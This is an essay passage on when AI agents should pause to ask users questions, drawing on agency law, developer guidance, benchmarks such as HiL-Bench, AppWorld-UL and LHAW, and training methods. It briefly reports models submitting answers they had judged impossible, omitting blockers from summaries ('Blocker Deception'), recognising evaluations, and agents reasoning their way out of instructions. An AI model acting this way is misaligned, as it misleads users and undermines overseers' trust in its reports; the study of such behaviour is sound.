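### Does "don't ask, just finish" cover this result?

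Now suppose the manager can be reached but has said, "Don't ask, just finish." The agent finds the data error. One argument for stopping anyway goes like this:

1. The instruction assumed a certain range of results.
2. This result lies outside that range.
3. The manager would probably want to know about it.

So the instruction does not settle whether to stop.

The usual support for the first premise comes from the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff (2013), who points out that a principal can rarely tell an agent what to do in every future circumstance, because nobody can anticipate them all. The American Law Institute applies similar thinking to disloyal conduct, such as taking a supplier's commission. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to such conduct in advance only for a specific act, or for a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

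But *Kennedy* shows how the same fact can support the opposite conclusion. If everyone knows that surprises are likely, an open-ended permission may be meant to cover them. "Don't ask, just finish" could be a prediction ("nothing will come up that needs me") or a delegation ("whatever comes up, you decide"). The first premise is true only of the prediction. The manager's reason may show which one they meant. A manager who says "don't ask, it's a routine report" is predicting, and one who says "don't ask, I trust you to sort it out" is delegating.

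A person can also say in advance that an instruction applies even if a particular surprise occurs, which rules out the argument that the instruction left that situation open. In *Malette v. Shulman*, decided by Ontario's Court of Appeal in 1990, an unconscious woman carried a card refusing blood "under any circumstances". A doctor gave her transfusions to save her life, and the court upheld damages against him. He could not argue that the card left emergencies open, because it was written for them. The instruction "Don't ask, even if the numbers turn out to be wrong" would likewise cover the discovery that the numbers were wrong.

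The second premise needs a better test than whether the manager foresaw the result. No one foresees a result in every detail, such as that exactly 31.4% of the lost subscribers would be students. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 has a more useful test for patients who refuse a treatment in advance. The refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the patient didn't anticipate and which would have affected the decision. A data error probably meets both conditions, since the manager assumed that subscriptions fell when giving the order. Poor support is a harder case, because anyone who orders an analysis of why customers left has presumably considered that the answer might be bad service, and may have wanted the campaign anyway.

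In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic recommends similar reasoning when instructions conflict with the needs of the people a model serves. In one example, a business tells the model to respond only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The business may have wanted English regardless, or it may have wanted formality and not thought of French speakers. If nothing else shows which it meant, the model might reply formally in both languages. This works because adding a second language takes only a few more lines, whereas running a second campaign would take much longer.

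Even if the third premise is true, it does not by itself show that the agent should wait, because people want to know many things that they don't want to be interrupted for. The Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would wish to have, subject to what the principal has said, but it does not generally require the agent to stop work and wait for a reply. For most surprises, a note at the top of the finished work would satisfy the manager's wish to know. Waiting is justified only when the manager would want to know in time to change the outcome.

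The argument's conclusion is therefore modest, and the instruction is still evidence that questions bother this manager. If "don't ask" means that a question subtracts more than 4 instead of 1, the agent should press ahead after every finding in the original example. But if the wrong work would do real damage, with a value of −20, a reply after a data error is worth 9, and even a strong dislike of questions may not justify pressing ahead.

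The most serious objection is that an agent could use the first premise to escape any instruction. Every instruction assumes something, and the agent judges whether the assumption has failed. An agent told not to delete files could reason that the user had not foreseen a full disk. Sitkoff worries mainly that human agents will use their discretion to favor themselves, and an agent that finds an instruction inconvenient has a motive to conclude that circumstances have changed.

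The best reply is that the argument can justify doing less than the instruction allows, or telling the user something, but never doing what the user has forbidden. The full disk then justifies stopping, but not moving or deleting the files. Section 3.09 similarly takes authority away without creating any.

This only partly answers the objection, because the agent would still be asking after the manager said "don't ask." An agent that sends a question whenever it finds something new has disobeyed the manager. So the exception should be narrow. The agent should ask only if it can state in one sentence which assumption failed and what evidence shows it, as in "The March cancellations were counted twice, and the corrected figures show no fall." Otherwise it should follow the instruction. When it does ask, it should include that sentence with its question, carry on with work that will be useful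 whatever the answer, and wait only before a step it can't undo. The manager can then check later whether the exception was justified.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' written guidance differs most in how it treats the harm from waiting. In its January text, Anthropic lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make a model annoying and less useful, but it also tells the model to ask when a task is genuinely ambiguous. Askell and Carlsmith add that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

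The guidance favors caution more strongly when an action is drastic or irreversible. Its advice for unclear situations is "If in doubt, don't," and the model is meant to accept "a worse expected outcome for a reduction in variance". Suppose going ahead has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, while waiting is worth a certain 6. Going ahead has a higher expected utility of 7, but the guidance would let the model wait. On a strict view that is a mistake, since utilities should already reflect how bad each outcome is. The rule makes more sense as protection against the model's own errors. If the true chance of disaster were 15%, going ahead would be worth only 5.5, less than waiting.

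Another of their rules is that the model should work from its best guess about what the people in charge currently want, rather than from "conclusions they haven’t yet reached", and check in if uncertain. After a data error, the subscription agent's best guess has been to switch to the other work, which yields 7.6. Read strictly, the rule forbids this, because the manager hasn't yet concluded that the campaign is pointless. Building the campaign as ordered yields only 4.4, so a reply is now worth 5.6 instead of 2.4. An agent therefore has much more reason to ask if it isn't allowed to anticipate its user's change of mind. However, Askell and Carlsmith list the rule among safety measures, so they may have had bigger departures in mind than a change of marketing plan.

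OpenAI's guidance for its models, the Model Spec, leans more toward carrying on. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The first instruction is close to assessing the value of information, but "as appropriate" leaves open how much a delay should count. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that a model acting as an agent is expected to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. In the overnight case, that suggests drafting the campaign but not sending it.

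Ranking human oversight above helpfulness, as Askell and Carlsmith do, doesn't settle how much a delay should count either. The ranking is clear enough when someone tells the agent to stop. It helps less when a manager has said "don't ask, just finish" and the agent finds a data error, because the manager's control over the agent includes the right to be left alone.

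## How to check whether an agent pauses well

A developer can tell a model to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" without knowing whether it will. To find out, testers give agents tasks in which they already know when a pause is worthwhile. They look for missed pauses, where the agent presses ahead even though stopping would have been worth the interruption, and needless pauses, where it stops for a reply that wasn't worth the interruption.

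Testers have to judge the agent's choice to pause or press ahead by what it knew at the time, not just by the finished work. If the subscription agent presses ahead after a price finding, it has made no mistake, even if the manager turns out to want something else. But it has missed a pause if it finds poor support and guesses, even if the guess turns out to be right.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

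Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents on 300 tasks, half software repairs and half questions to answer by querying a database. Each task contains three to five hidden obstacles, 1,131 in all. Of these, 42% are missing information that the agent needs, such as how short a stop must be to count as a "quick pit stop". Another 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. Reviewers rejected any obstacle that an agent could overcome by searching or by a lucky guess.

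The agent can discover most obstacles only after it starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the obstacles in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, a language model with a list of the obstacles and their solutions. If a question targets a listed obstacle, the model gives the solution. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

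Two numbers describe how well an agent asks:

*Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked*

*Recall = obstacles resolved by asking ÷ all obstacles*

Needless questions lower precision, and missed ones lower recall. Ask-F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five obstacles has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

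When Trinh and colleagues supplied all the missing information in advance, four models passed 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks. When the same models had to ask for the information, they passed 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the software tasks. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The table gives results for these four models and six others on both kinds of task.

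| Model | Tasks passed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
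| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents ask, because an agent has to resolve every obstacle to pass. An agent that independently resolved each of four obstacles 53% of the time would resolve all four in about 8% of attempts. For the same reason, passing depends much more on recall than on precision. Kimi had a higher Ask-F1 than GLM but passed fewer tasks.

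The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked between one and two questions per task and often acted confidently on wrong beliefs. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions on the database tasks, many of them too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway.

### Can training improve the score?

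Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and held out 30 tasks of each kind for testing. During training, the model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received the share of obstacles it had found, so finding one of four added another 0.25. In a four-obstacle task, asking a question therefore raises the model's expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new obstacle.

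Both copies passed more new tasks of the kind they had trained on, with higher precision and recall. Each also improved on the other kind, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone, rather than learning tricks specific to databases or software.

The transfer is encouraging, but the trained copies may simply have learned that there is always something to ask about and that narrow questions get answers. That would improve their results on both kinds of task, because both use the same simulated human, which answers only narrow questions, and every task hides at least three obstacles. Testing the trained copies on tasks with nothing hidden would help to show whether this explains the transfer.

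### What Ask-F1 leaves out

The lack of such tasks is a problem for the measure as well as the training. When a task has no obstacles, calculating recall requires dividing by zero, so Ask-F1 can't score an agent on tasks where it should ask nothing. In the subscription example, those are the tasks where the cause is price, which make up half of the total.

Ask-F1 also weights every obstacle equally. In the subscription example, a missed pause loses 3 after a finding of poor support and 1.4 after a data error, while a needless pause after a price finding loses 0.6. The next table applies these figures to 100 tasks. Of these, 50 lead to a price finding, 30 to poor support and 20 to a data error. For Ask-F1, each worthwhile pause counts as one obstacle.

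| When the agent pauses | Missed pauses | Needless pauses | Ask-F1 | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every finding | 0 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Only after poor support | 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| After every data error, but only a third of poor-support findings | 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Never | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 |

If all mistakes count equally, always pausing and never pausing look equally bad, with 50 mistakes each, although never pausing loses almost four times as much. Ask-F1 ranks those two correctly, but it gives the same score of 0.75 to an agent that misses every data error and an agent that misses most support findings, even though the second loses more than twice as much. It also ranks the second agent above one that always pauses, which loses only half as much.

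The last column avoids these errors by measuring loss against the best policy:

*Loss = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy*

The best policy here must be the best one available to an agent with the same information as the one being tested. Comparing the tested agent with one that knew what the manager was thinking would penalize it for bad luck.

The drawback is that testers have to choose values for the payoffs and the penalty for pausing, and the ranking can depend on them. If a question subtracted 3 instead of 1, the best policy would be to ask only about poor support. Always pausing would then lose 1.42 per task, and never pausing would lose only 0.30. Testers should report the loss at several penalties, so that developers whose users hate interruptions can look up the loss at a higher one.

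HiL-Bench has two further gaps. Each question can resolve at most one obstacle, so an agent gets no credit for raising four points in one well-organized message, though that might suit the user best. A question also counts the same whenever it is asked, even if the agent has already done work that the answer will force it to redo.

### Removing information from the request

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) included some tasks in which asking is unnecessary. They started with complete requests from the three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues also used, and deleted one or two details about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. They then ran agents on each shortened request several times to see whether the deletion mattered. Of the 285 requests they kept, 121 are "outcome-critical", meaning every attempt failed. Another 94 are "divergent", with mixed results, and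 70 are "benign", because agents reliably worked out what was missing.

This is better than having a language model guess which details matter, but the labels depend on which agents did the trial runs. A more capable agent might find a file that the earlier ones could not, and then it would not need to ask a question that was labeled worthwhile.

On MCP-Atlas, one of the benchmarks, the option to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%, compared with 100% on the complete requests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked well over twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pu and colleagues account for this difference by dividing the gain by the number of questions.

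That ratio is useful for comparing two agents that gain the same amount, but it can favor an agent that asks too little. The highest ratio of any model was Gemini 3 Pro's on simulated office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of trials and gained just 4.8 points. In the subscription example, an agent that asks only about poor support gains 4 per question before the deduction for asking. The best policy also asks about data errors, which lowers its average gain per question to 3.36, so it has a lower ratio than the worse policy.

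Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was a busy executive. Its gain in average progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 points to 16.7 with the executive. This shows that the agent can adjust how much it asks, but not that it can work out the right amount, because the prompt about the executive also told it to interrupt only if it would otherwise make a factual mistake, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

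### Asking only if something happens

In LHAW, the user had already decided on the missing detail before the task began. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subscription example. Its agents use nine simulated apps for shopping, email, payments and so on. Of the 516 tasks, 102 leave out a necessary detail, 102 turn out to be impossible as stated, and 102 concern confirmation. The other 210 combine two or three of these problems.

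In the confirmation tasks, the user tells the agent to check with them if a certain condition arises. In one task, the user is buying things for a brother, who has sent the money but often forgets to mention items. If the payment doesn't match the total price, the agent should ask the user to check with the brother. The payment doesn't match, and when the agent asks, the user replies that the brother also wants a paper shredder. In another task, the user wants a coffee maker for at most $170, and the condition for asking does not arise. If the agent asks anyway, the user says there was no need.

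These tasks test whether an agent notices that a condition holds, but not whether it can judge when to ask, because the user has already decided that. The subscription manager would have to say "Check with me unless it's price" for the agent's task to be equally easy.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 61% of the confirmation tasks, 62% of the impossible ones, 50% of those with a missing detail and 36% of the combined ones. An agent using GPT-5.5 completed 42% of all tasks. It completed 78% when it had the user's answers in advance and 13% when the user refused to answer. Much of the difficulty is therefore in deciding what to ask and acting on the replies.

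The main score requires the agent to ask every question on a list but does not penalize extra ones. The researchers chose this because many tasks have several valid solutions, so a question missing from the list may still be sensible. As a result, needless questions about the coffee maker don't lower the agent's score. The list can also include unnecessary questions. In one task, the user forgot to invite one coworker to an event, and the list has a separate question about each of five people. An agent that asks about the right person first has no reason to ask about the other four. The researchers report precision separately, and it was about 60% for the Opus agent.

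The next table shows which contingent preferences each benchmark can test.

| Kind of wish | HiL-Bench | LHAW | AppWorld-UL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated preference | Yes, usually discovered midway | Yes, missing from the request | Yes |
| If-then wish | No | No | Yes, if the user states the condition |
| Unachievable preference | Partly, through contradictory requests | No | Yes |
| Triggered preference | No | No | Only as a scripted reply |

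*AcCoRD* does test triggered preferences, but its simulated users also follow a script.

### How far can testers trust simulated users?

AppWorld-UL reports only four errors in a hand check of 312 of its simulated user's replies. This shows that the simulated user follows its instructions, but it doesn't show whether the simulated user behaves like a person.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent with simulated and real users on tasks from τ-bench, where the agent handles customer service for a shop. Changing only the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference that could easily reverse the ranking of two agents.

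They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With Americans, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, but there were differences in both directions at individual difficulty levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. The average gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

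Some of that gap would appear even if the simulation were perfect. The researchers sorted the tasks using five simulated runs each, and a task an agent completes 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. But chance is unlikely to explain why the gap differed between groups. It was 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second.

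Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for real customers, and were about twice as likely to use polite phrases. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with real ones. Real customers misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions.

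*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports similar differences between 31 simulated users and 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

These differences could distort a test of pausing. A simulated user who volunteers information early leaves the agent with less to ask about, so the agent may seem to miss fewer pauses than it would with real people. A simulated user who always answers correctly also makes each pause look more valuable. For example, the subscription agent's pause after a data error is worthwhile with a simulated manager who is always right, but needless with a real one who is right 80% of the time.

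Replacing the simulated users with paid participants solves only part of the problem, because participants may also be following written instructions about what to want, as they were in *Lost in Simulation*. To test triggered preferences, researchers need people with a real stake in the result, like the students who used Viappiani and colleagues' tool to look for housing.

### Obstacles the agent never mentions

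An agent that presses ahead can still tell the user what it found. Scores for pausing ignore whether it does.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the benchmarks above, "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". It can also ask while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two of them they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

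OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this called "Blocker Deception". A user who isn't told about a missing file is equally uninformed whether the model meant to mislead, as the name suggests, or simply left this out of its summary.

If the subscription agent guesses after finding poor support, the result is worth 7.9 when 54% of managers notice wrong work, but only 6.0 if the agent leaves out the finding and nobody notices. The agent failed to pause in both cases, so testers should score reporting separately. They can plant a finding in a task and check whether the agent's final message mentions it near the top, in a footnote, or not at all. Reporting matters most for users who have said "don't ask", since the final message may be their only chance to learn what happened.

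### The same task with two findings

To see whether an agent pauses because of what it found, testers can run the same task twice, changing only the finding and keeping the request, the tools and the length of the work the same. In the subscription task, the customer data could point to price in one version and to poor support in the other. The agent should pause only in the support version.

A tester needs both versions, because an agent that always stops after an analysis would pass the support version without understanding the finding, and an agent that never asks anything would pass the price version. Suppose two agents both pause in 60% of support versions, but one also pauses in 60% of price versions and the other in only 10%. The first is responding to something other than the finding, perhaps the wording of the request or the end of a long step.

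Testers can score an agent by counting the pairs in which it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always pauses or never pauses scores zero. One that pauses at random, whatever it finds, gets at most a quarter of pairs right on average. In 20 pairs, it has at most about a 4% chance of getting nine or more right, so even a small test can be informative.

LHAW also compares versions of a task, but it changes what the user says rather than what the agent finds. The coffee maker task in AppWorld-UL is closer to half of a matched pair, where the other half would be the same purchase with the condition met.

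A carelessly written pair can be too easy to pass. If the support version contains angry complaints and the price version contains only figures, an agent might pause only because the text looks alarming. Testers can check for this by adding a finding that looks serious but shouldn't change the plan, such as a warning that the company counted two customers twice among thousands. They can also keep the finding about poor support and change the goal. If the manager wants to send former customers a legally required notice instead of a discount, poor support is no reason to stop. An agent that pauses for the discount but not for the notice has related the finding to the manager's goal.

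The tester still has to know which finding deserves a pause. One way to find out is to show each finding to people who run subscription businesses and count how many would change the plan. If 5% would change it after a finding about price and 50% would after a finding of poor support, the tester can use those proportions to calculate the loss from each mistake.

Even a good pair may not predict how an agent behaves at work, because the agent may recognize the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Developers could reduce this problem by building pairs from real tasks that users have agreed to share, changing only the intermediate finding in a copy.

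## How to train an agent to pause well

A developer whose agent fails to pause when it should can either leave the model unchanged and calculate the value of each question separately, as REVOIR does, or train the model to pause. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward.

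### Why ordinary training favors pressing ahead

Developers often base the reward on one reply at a time. Suppose the subscription agent has found poor support, and a rater compares two replies, a finished campaign and a question. The campaign has an expected utility of 6. The question delivers no work, so the rater prefers the campaign. If the conversation had continued, the question would have led to the right work, with a utility of 9 after the deduction for asking.

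*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was complete code that also converted everything to lowercase and removed common words, though the user had asked for neither. The other first asked about the user's preferences. A language model that judged the helpfulness of each reply alone rated the code higher. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Only a score that included the next two or three turns strongly favored the question.

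Training on fully specified tasks has a similar effect. If every request includes instructions for each possible finding, a question can't improve the work and only takes up the user's time. The best policy is then never to ask, and the agent gets no practice with incomplete requests.

An agent may also notice a problem and still fail to pause, like the model in HiL-Bench that wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in three models making decisions in a simulated shop. The study trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity which of two products was the better one to click on. In about 40% of decisions, the classifier identified the better product while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in about 10%. These agents had no user to ask, but the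 result suggests that some training should teach agents to act on what they have already worked out.

### Rewards for whole conversations

Wu and colleagues trained a model on the consequences of its replies. After each possible reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reward was an average over several such continuations:

*Reward for a reply = average of (task score − penalty for length + engagement score)*

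The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1, so further questions don't increase it once a conversation is long enough. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared their trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the same model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. With simulated users, training raised the share of math problems solved from 12.5% to 16.5% and the average pass rate on coding tasks from 11% to 13%. The advertised 18.5% improvement is relative to these low starting points.

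In a further study, 201 people each wrote a short document with one of the assistants. Those who had the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. But everyone had to complete at least eight conversation turns, so we can't tell from this study how many questions people would have chosen to answer. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", so its questions may have prompted new wishes as well as revealing existing ones.

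The trained model also asked more needless questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10% for the original model, and on 53% of ambiguous ones, up from 16%. If a missed pause and a needless one are equally bad, the training helps only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tested different ways to add up the rewards within a conversation. In one of their eight test environments, the agent has to guess what a simulated user is thinking of. A good question earns nothing by itself, although it narrows down the possibilities. When the researchers rewarded each turn only for its own result, training collapsed. It worked better to give every turn credit for the whole conversation, with later rewards counting for less:

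*Score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

Here r₁ is the reward on the first turn, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With this scoring, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.565 on the tests, compared with 0.508 when the score was the sum of the rewards.

In the subscription example, setting γ to 0.9 would reproduce the usual deduction, because a question delays the right work by one turn and reduces its value from 10 to 9. But in a task worth 100, the same question would reduce the value by 10, even though it takes no more of the manager's time. A developer who wants the agent to respect the user's time should subtract a separate penalty for each interruption.

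Another approach is to reward several goals at once. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined rewards for completing the task, limiting the effort that questions require, and following the user's preferences about how to interact. On software repair and web research, the trained agents scored an average of 16.7 points higher than strong models, including GPT-5. They also adapted to preferences absent from training. The comparison somewhat favors the trained agents, since their training rewarded the same goals the researchers measured.

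Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, rewarded an agent for putting its reasoning and its question in the required format, and for asking a question that a language model judged relevant, clear and specific. The agent got no reward for completing the task, but its success rate on simulated travel and restaurant bookings still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

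Training on pairs of conversations, one in which the agent asks and succeeds and one in which it doesn't ask and fails, worked almost as well, at 45.7%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend much on this reward, which is flawed because a good question always earns more than no question, even when the agent has nothing to find out. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not penalize unnecessary questions and that an agent could exploit this.

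### Recovering what the user left out

Asking fewer questions does not always mean less work for the user. The best evidence comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), which measured the quality of the result and several kinds of burden with real users.

Each training task started with a detailed description of a photograph. A language model broke the description into separate details, hid between one and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, a version of the small open model Qwen3 8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a new description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

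This reward is closely related to the value of information. If a question's value is the improvement it brings, the values of all the questions in a conversation add up to the difference between the final result and the result without any questions. The result without questions is the same for every attempt at a given request, so rewarding the final result rewards the total value of the questions. Questions that help only in combination, such as the two about calling former subscribers and offering a free month, therefore get credit too.

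The assistant made 32 attempts at each training request, and the researchers adjusted it according to how each attempt compared with the average. It gained nothing from details that every attempt guessed correctly. The table shows the share of hidden details recovered on new requests.

| Assistant | Asks nothing | Asks one question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained | 13.6% | 78.2% |

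Training did not make the assistant better at guessing, so the gain came from its questions. But when trained assistants could decide when to stop, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. During training, the assistant had kept asking until it reached a set number of questions or the simulated user lost patience, so it had never practiced stopping. Training with impatient users didn't help either. An assistant trained that way recovered 65.9% of details from impatient users, while one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

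The researchers then tested the original and trained assistants with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request that would reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The figures below are averages per round.

| Measure | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
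| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant asked 43% fewer questions, but the questions and answers contained 37% more words in total because both were longer. A developer who penalizes each question equally will therefore encourage an agent to put more into each one. Time is probably the best of these measures of burden, but some of the time saved may have been waiting time, since the trained assistant generated about half as much text in total, mainly because it reasoned less before replying.

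The gain in similarity almost doubled but remained small, and a similarity score doesn't measure whether people liked the images better. Participants who answered three to five questions got a clear benefit from the trained assistant, but those who answered one or none did not. This is further evidence that the gain came from better questions.

The study tested what the assistant asks, but not whether it asks at the right time, because the assistant continued until the participant stopped it. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so their target stayed the same. M R and colleagues say that studying preferences that change along the way requires further experiments.

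### Rewards for each decision to ask

To teach an agent when to ask, developers can reward the decision itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, did this for a simulated household robot that helps people over several days. Before acting, the robot decides whether to ask what the person intends or what help they need. If *c* is the penalty for asking, its reward is:

| What the robot does | A question was needed | No question was needed |
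|---|---|---|
| Asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| Does not ask | −1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that a question is needed. The expected rewards are then:

*Asking: p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = p − c*

*Not asking: p(−1) + (1 − p)(1) = 1 − 2p*

Asking is better when *p* − *c* is greater than 1 − 2*p*, which simplifies to:

*p > (1 + c) / 3*

With a penalty of 0.2, for example, the robot should ask when it is more than 40% likely to need the answer. Even if questions are free, the threshold is still one-third. This is strange because, under the value-of-information calculation, a free question is worth asking whenever the answer could improve the choice. The table gives a different result because the robot earns 1 for correctly staying silent but 0 for doing the right thing after a free, unnecessary question.

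Like a fixed confidence threshold, the rule ignores what is at stake. In the subscription example, *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong. The next table compares the 40% rule with the best choice for three amounts of wrong work.

| Finding | Chance of a wrong guess | 40% rule | Wrong work worth 2 | Wrong work worth −20 | Wrong work worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5% | Press ahead | Press ahead | Ask | Press ahead |
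| Poor support | 50% | Ask | Ask | Ask | Press ahead |
| Error in the data | 30% | Press ahead | Ask | Ask | Press ahead |

With the usual payoffs, the rule fails to pause after a data error. No value of *c* between 0 and 1 produces all three columns on the right.

He and colleagues also trained a version with separate penalties for asking and for acting wrongly. Its expected penalty is lowest if it asks when *p* exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for acting wrongly. In the subscription example, that ratio is 1/8, which is the correct threshold. However, this version uses the same penalty for every error, so a developer would still have to vary it from task to task.

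In the household tests, both learned versions were highly accurate and asked a moderate number of questions. A robot using a model prompted with examples was also highly accurate, but it asked the most questions. The learned versions often asked more at first and less once they had a history with the person, which is sensible when old answers remain useful.

### Paired examples

An agent can learn to make the right decisions for the wrong reasons. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. When trained on ordinary examples of good stopping points, the model became more likely to stop as conversations grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said.

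They corrected this with pairs of nearly identical conversations. They found a point where a single answer raised the success rate of a separate diagnostic model by at least 50%, then replaced that last question and answer with a less useful exchange, so that the success rate fell below 30%. They labeled the original conversation "terminate" and the altered one "continue". Both were equally long, so length could not explain the labels. A model trained on the pairs became most likely to stop just after the patient gave the crucial information.

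Liu and colleagues also added written explanations of each decision, and they say that both the pairs and the explanations are essential. Most of their results support this, but one test does not. On 102 new conversations, half of them altered, the original model made the right decision 57% of the time, compared with 85% for the model trained on pairs alone and 66% for the model trained on both.

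A developer could build similar training data from matched test pairs that differ only in the finding, labeling the price version "press ahead" and the support version "pause". Liu and colleagues were able to derive their labels from the correct diagnosis, which existed before the conversation began. But to label a contingent preference, the developer has to know how often a finding changes what people want.

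### Learning from past requests for help

One way to train an agent to pause well is to use records of earlier pauses. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot explorer on records of 134 simulated missions in which an operator sometimes guided it. They based the simulated guidance on how human operators behaved in an earlier study. The robot learned to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would add. The second estimate matters because some operators give poor directions.

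In a trial with 20 people and a real four-legged robot, participants supervised three ten-minute missions while also checking the robot's photographs.

| When the robot asks for help | Area explored | Requests for help | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 569 m² | 0 | 51.5 |
| When its movement or progress falls below fixed limits | 596 m² | 17.0 | 43.8 |
| When the learned policy recommends it | 678 m² | 10.7 | 39.5 |

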